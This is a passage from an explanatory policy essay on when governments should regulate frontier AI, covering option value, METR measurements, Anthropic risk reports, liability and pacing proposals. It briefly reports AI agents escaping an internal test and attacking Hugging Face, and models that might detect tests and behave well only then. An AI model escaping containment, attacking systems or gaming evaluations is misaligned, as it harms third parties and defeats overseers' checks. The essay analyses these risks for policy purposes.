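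Critics of early regulation have a fair case here. The governor thought the law was flawed when he signed it, and almost every legislator eventually voted to replace it. The legislators who first passed it seem to have underestimated how much work it would require of businesses. But new technology did not make the law obsolete, since employers and lenders were using such systems before 2024 and still are. Legislators also corrected it before companies had to comply, although any that prepared early wasted some of their effort.

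The new date, January 2027, is also under pressure. Draft rules published in October kept it, with a promise that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked that the duties start at least 12 months after the final rules. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a July proposal against state AI laws, even though the state had already repealed the ban.

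### Fears that faded

Sometimes a law turns out to be unnecessary because the harm never arrives. In their 2023 paper *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro describe a cycle in which fear of an invention rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides. In the 1920s, as records helped spread jazz, newspapers blamed the music for murder and one doctor blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro use this history to argue for a pause on rules aimed at generative AI.

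The examples show that confident predictions of moral collapse deserve suspicion. They are weaker evidence that people should leave new technology unregulated, because Grady and Castro selected technologies that most people now like, rather than ones like leaded petrol. Some of the fears were also partly right, since cinemas dismissed most of their musicians once films had sound. Society also set rules for some of these technologies. American states and cities censored films for decades, and musicians won royalties from record companies after a recording ban that began in 1942.

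Dickinson likewise describes a cycle in which "we marvel, then we fear, then we regulate", and calls the resulting laws panicked and prone to overreach. That description fits California's election deepfake law, which a court found far too broad. It fits the table as a whole less well, because half of the 18 rules that have taken effect were four years or more in coming.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that regulators had acted against a health or environmental risk that was not real, and checked each against scientific reviews. A case counted as a false alarm only if there was an actual regulation and at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four qualified: limits on saccharin, limits on food irradiation, measures against a corn disease, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination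 campaign in the United States, which led to some deaths.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The study's strict test keeps its count of false alarms low. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the count would be about 33, or three in eight. The study shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it can't show how often precautionary rules in general are mistaken, because it started from critics' complaints.

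Some of the remaining cases are better examples of fears that faded without rules. Scientists once suspected that coffee caused pancreatic cancer, and a small study in 1998 led many parents to fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. Regulators restricted neither coffee nor the vaccine, and later evidence did not support the fears.

The closest parallel among the AI cases is the fear that Facebook's feed was polarising ordinary users. Experiments around the 2020 election did not support that fear, so a law passed in 2016 to stop polarisation might have changed the feed for little benefit. The fear has since weakened, but later results from X have kept it from disappearing.

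## When rules for frontier models should start to apply

A government that waits to regulate frontier models may avoid Colorado's mistake of passing a law it soon had to replace. But waiting may allow permanent damage, as happened once people had downloaded unfiltered image generators. Whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late depends on what lawmakers would learn by waiting and how much could go wrong in the meantime.

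### Waiting as an option

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) defends patience with an idea from finance, the real option, which is the right but not the obligation to make an investment later. A company that owns land with copper under it can watch the copper price before paying for a mine, and being able to avoid a loss-making mine is worth money. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators hold the same kind of option. On this view, a law passed today has to be good enough to justify giving up the chance to write a better-informed one later.

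He thinks AI is still regulated in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and agencies can also use consumer protection and product recall powers. For existential risks, he thinks detection matters more than prevention. Events in June 2026 partly support him, since a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models within a day, without any new law. But withdrawing a model from customers would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke out of an internal test the following month.

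Waiting to regulate is less useful if something irreversible can happen first. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, illustrate this version of Collingridge's dilemma with a pandemic. Closing a border works best before a virus spreads, which is also when officials know least about it. Kolt et al. therefore think the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves.

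A calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a rule costs society C a year and lawmakers could wait L years before introducing it. Waiting saves C × L. But there is a probability p that the feared harm is real, in which case waiting allows harm of H a year, plus damage of R that no later rule can repair. The expected loss from waiting is therefore p × (H × L + R). The table uses the invented values C = 1, L = 3, p = 0.2 and H = 4.

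| Case | Saved by waiting | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later rules can repair everything (R = 0) | 3 | 2.4 | Wait |
| Some damage is permanent (R = 10) | 3 | 4.4 | Act now |
| R = 10, but the rule prevents only half the harm | 3 | 2.2 | Wait |
| R = 10, but a needless rule stays in force five extra years | 7 | 4.4 | Wait |

The first two rows assume that the rule would prevent all the harm, that three years of waiting would reveal whether the danger is real, and that lawmakers would then act at once. They also assume that a later rule would be no better than an early one and that costs count equally in every year. Three years is a realistic value for L, since the first binding duties on frontier models came about three years after ChatGPT's release.

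With these numbers, acting early is better than waiting if the permanent damage exceeds 3, or three years of the rule's cost. The third row matters because several of the laws on earlier technologies went largely unenforced. Anyone can use this calculation to justify almost any rule by choosing a large enough R, so people who want early rules need to explain how the permanent damage would happen.

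### Learning with time or learning with use

Economists have modeled this trade-off more carefully. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that speeds up economic growth but might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not go back to the old technology. Society does not know at first how dangerous the technology is, but grows more confident that it is safe with each year that passes without a disaster. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, a more promising technology should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies left alone would move too fast, since they bear only part of the damage.

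Joshua Gans, another economist, replied that this depends on how society learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives as time passes. If people instead learn about harms by using the technology, slower adoption means slower learning. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises the result as showing that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. Gans finds the argument stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

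Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After one safe year, they should lower their estimate to about 11%. But if only a few companies use it, a dangerous technology might have just a 5% chance of causing a disaster that year. A safe year is then weaker evidence and should lower the estimate only to about 19%.

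Gans's argument applies well to many ordinary harms from chatbots, such as emotional dependence, which developers can discover and correct after release. It applies poorly to a catastrophe, because people would learn of the danger by suffering it. People can learn the same lesson from small accidents, with less harm. Regulators learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage, but Hugging Face had not agreed to bear that risk.

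### How far models advance in a year

METR, one of the groups that investigated that attack, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

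Three and a third such doublings fit in a year, so after a year's delay models can complete tasks roughly ten times longer. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At the same pace, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later. Three years would bring a thousandfold increase, though it would be rash to assume the trend will last that long. The EU gave developers 12 months between the start of the AI Act's duties for new models and the start of enforcement, long enough for one tenfold increase at this pace.

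The measure leaves out a lot. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for a hacker, who can try again, but is far too unreliable to run a power station. The tasks mostly involve software, so they show little about a model's abilities in biology or persuasion. A time horizon also does not show whether a model would misbehave, how well its safeguards work or how many people could use it to cause harm, so a model that handles tasks ten times longer is not necessarily ten times more dangerous.

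METR's tests are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still saw the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research. The doubling time is therefore better evidence that a detailed rule will soon be out of date than of how much harm a delay would cause.

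### Whether waiting produces the information

Rinehart's option is valuable only if lawmakers learn something while they wait. The risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 is one test of whether they do. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests of whether models could automate AI research had saturated, so they could no longer be used to distinguish between strong models. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in a filter related to chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further limitations, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

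In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable, so it supports waiting for only a short time.

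The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review in November, about AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

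METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the public saw less this time because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean legislators have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing key evidence behind them. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

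Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing alignment tests. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it.

Waiting has still produced knowledge that nobody could have had in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that slowing down in response to early calls for a pause would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents. He considers current models a rich source of insight.

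But companies hold most of that insight, as they did with recommender algorithms. A government that waits without a right to see the evidence will learn mostly what developers choose to publish. Disclosure duties should therefore come before restrictions on what developers may build. They are less burdensome, and they let governments learn more while they wait.

### Before training, before release or after

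A rule can also apply at different points in a model's life. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes three, using a bank's lending software as its main example. A regulator could forbid the bank from training the software on certain data, inspect the finished software before the bank uses it, or punish the bank for the loans it later makes.

They think rules for the finished software are especially promising. Restrictions before training are rigid, because nobody yet knows what the software will do. Penalties based on results can punish a bank for bad luck, such as a recession that makes careful borrowers default. Inspecting the software shows what the bank chose, and officials can do it before anyone is harmed. Officials cannot inspect a human loan officer's future decisions this way.

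| Stage | Example for a frontier model | What officials can know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Report large training runs or ban certain kinds of system | Planned computing power and data | Catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones |
| Before release | Test the finished model | How it behaves in tests | The developer may already be using it internally |
| After release | Report incidents and pay for harm | What went wrong | Comes too late for permanent damage |

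The stage a rule covers can differ from the stage at which officials check compliance. A law could require every model to pass a safety test before release but have officials look at the results only after an accident. Checking only after an accident saves money, and Gillis and colleagues accept that a regulator with few staff may prefer it. This approach makes more sense for unfair lending, where a bank can compensate borrowers, than for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

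Their framework needs another stage for frontier models. A bank's software doesn't affect borrowers until the bank uses it, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. Rules for the finished model would have to start when a developer first runs it with access to tools or other computers.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), goes further and argues that rules should apply before training starts, because tests miss too much. Users can add tools to a released model or, for as little as $200, retrain it to remove its safeguards. A capable model may detect a test and behave well during it. Someone could also steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release. CFG wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too risky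 to build and to require safety guarantees for the rest.

These are good reasons not to rely on release tests alone. But a ban before training requires officials to predict which training runs will produce a dangerous model, and they still can't reliably tell a model's particular abilities from its size and data. A simple rule can go wrong, as the AI Act's computing threshold did when it missed DeepSeek-V3. Requiring developers to report large runs and secure their computers before training seems easier to justify than deciding at that point which models may exist.

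### Triggers and expiry dates

Lawmakers can also pass a rule now and have its duties start only when a model reaches a set level of ability. This could prevent a late law without imposing needless costs on developers of weak models. Computing power is the usual trigger. A capability trigger would track danger more closely, but it needs tests that work, and METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. The uncertainty over Anthropic's early-warning threshold also shows that a model could pass a trigger months before experts agree that it has.

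Lawmakers could deal with this by deciding in advance what happens when tests are inconclusive. If the duties applied unless a developer could show that its model fell below the threshold, uncertainty would no longer delay protection, but some companies with safe models would have to comply unnecessarily. Like the precautionary principle, this rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, but only for models close to the threshold.

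It also matters who can change the threshold at which rules apply. Anthropic updated its own thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its first two risk reports. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but if the threshold is law, the company should not be able to change it alone. Kolt and colleagues note that the main AI frameworks allow officials to revise them but do not specify what evidence would justify a revision. They do not see this as necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate everything.

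An expiry clause, like the sunset clauses that Marchant recommends, addresses the last row of the calculation above. The rule has an 80% chance of proving needless. If repealing it then takes five extra years, the expected cost of acting early rises by 4, enough to make waiting the better choice. Automatic expiry avoids that increase. But a necessary rule could also lapse because legislators cannot agree, a serious risk in a Congress that has never passed a law on frontier models. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting strict limits expire while keeping the duty to report incidents.

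### Liability and insurance

Liability law does not require lawmakers to pick the right moment for rules to start. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful from the beginning. That incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its shareholders would lose no more than if it had caused $50 billion.

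Requiring insurance might help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. It could also make things worse, since an insured company has less to lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds examples of both. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have encouraged box-ticking or underpriced their policies to win customers.

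Trout proposes a narrow requirement to insure against AI catastrophes, and thinks a broad one covering every AI risk would work badly. A specialised insurer would cover a few major developers, who would ideally own it together. No developer could meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout has an interest in the idea because he works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The main practical problem with his proposal is pricing a disaster that has never happened, and he looks to nuclear accidents and terrorism for precedents. Even a well-designed scheme would only complement other rules, because money cannot repair the worst outcomes.

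### Amodei's proposals

In 2026 the argument moved from the timing of rules to whether governments should slow development. In June, Amodei wrote that early policies were at least a year behind the technology. He wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

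By September he wanted developers to slow down. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, a law that takes three years will come too late. But he was forecasting what models that did not yet exist would do, and he runs a company that sells AI models.

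His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for legislation:

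- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a slower pace at the frontier

He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios expected others to accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its lead. Amodei's interests are a good reason to check his proposals carefully, but they do not show that the proposals are wrong. His call for legislation in November answers part of Karpf's objection.

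SE Gyges (2026) makes a more specific criticism of the embedded evaluators in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority beyond what Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Legislation could give evaluators similar authority, but it would also need to set rules on conflicts of interest and fund enough staff.

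Congress may become more receptive to AI rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, though President Trump may resist whatever they pass.

### The AI Futures Project's proposals

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a much longer delay. It proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Semafor reports that its plan involves a temporary pause agreed between the United States and China. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* added four options that the United States could adopt alone:

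- **A temporary pause.** Companies could run existing models for customers but not improve them.
- **Shares of computing power.** Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. At METR's doubling time, those models would handle tasks nearly six times shorter than the newest ones could.
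- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, which would have to stay below a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group considers the risk ceiling the best option if governments can make it work, because it slows companies only where doing so reduces danger. It admits that a 1% monthly ceiling is far higher than the limit of one in a billion per flight hour that American regulators set for catastrophic failures in aircraft. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months and 66% in three years. A long slowdown would therefore need a ceiling that falls over time.

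The other weaknesses it lists are also serious. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are harder to abuse, but most of the extra time they gained would come while models are still fairly weak. The group thinks extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research.

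Gan uses the group's example to ask who should give up computing power for safety research. In his baseline, a company uses 50% of its computing power to improve models, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts that chance to 51%. Both estimates depend on assumed risks, so they are not forecasts. The result about timing is more useful, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. A government could therefore require safety research well before it needs to slow companies down.

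Supporters of rapid development reject the premise that superintelligence would be so dangerous. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a middle position. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is much less clear how much this would speed up AI development or what risks it would bring. It still recommends some preparation, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

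Option value also supports preparation, because Rinehart's regulators can safely wait only if they could act quickly later. That takes trained inspectors, access to companies and legal powers, which a government has to arrange in advance. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation with AI to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, IFP reports.

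### The race with China

Another argument for waiting is that rules would help China catch up. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that an unregulated sprint would not give the United States a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a small lead could equally be a reason to avoid any delay. The AI Futures Project responds more directly that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models and might steal them. This effect would weaken as Chinese developers rely more on their own research, so the case for strict limits is stronger if China accepts them too.

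### Where the comparison with earlier technologies holds

Frontier developers resemble Facebook more than Clearview because they are few, large and dependent on customers in places where regulators can reach them. An early rule therefore has a good chance of changing what they do. As with recommender algorithms, the companies hold most of the evidence. Once people had downloaded a powerful model, it would be as hard to recall as Stable Diffusion.

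Frontier models are less comparable to earlier AI in the harm they might cause. Facial recognition and deepfakes hurt people one at a time, so courts and lawmakers could respond to each case. The worst outcomes people fear from frontier models might leave no chance to correct mistakes. These outcomes are also still forecasts, and better evidence has weakened some earlier fears, such as those about Facebook's feed and polarisation. Governments have to judge the forecasts without yet having the kind of evidence that settled earlier arguments.

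The biggest difference is that frontier models can cause harm before they are released. Facial recognition, feeds and chatbots affected the public mainly once many people used or encountered them, so it made sense to measure the delay from mass deployment. One of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face had not been released. A rule that took effect on the day of its release would have had no rule delay but would still have come after the attack.
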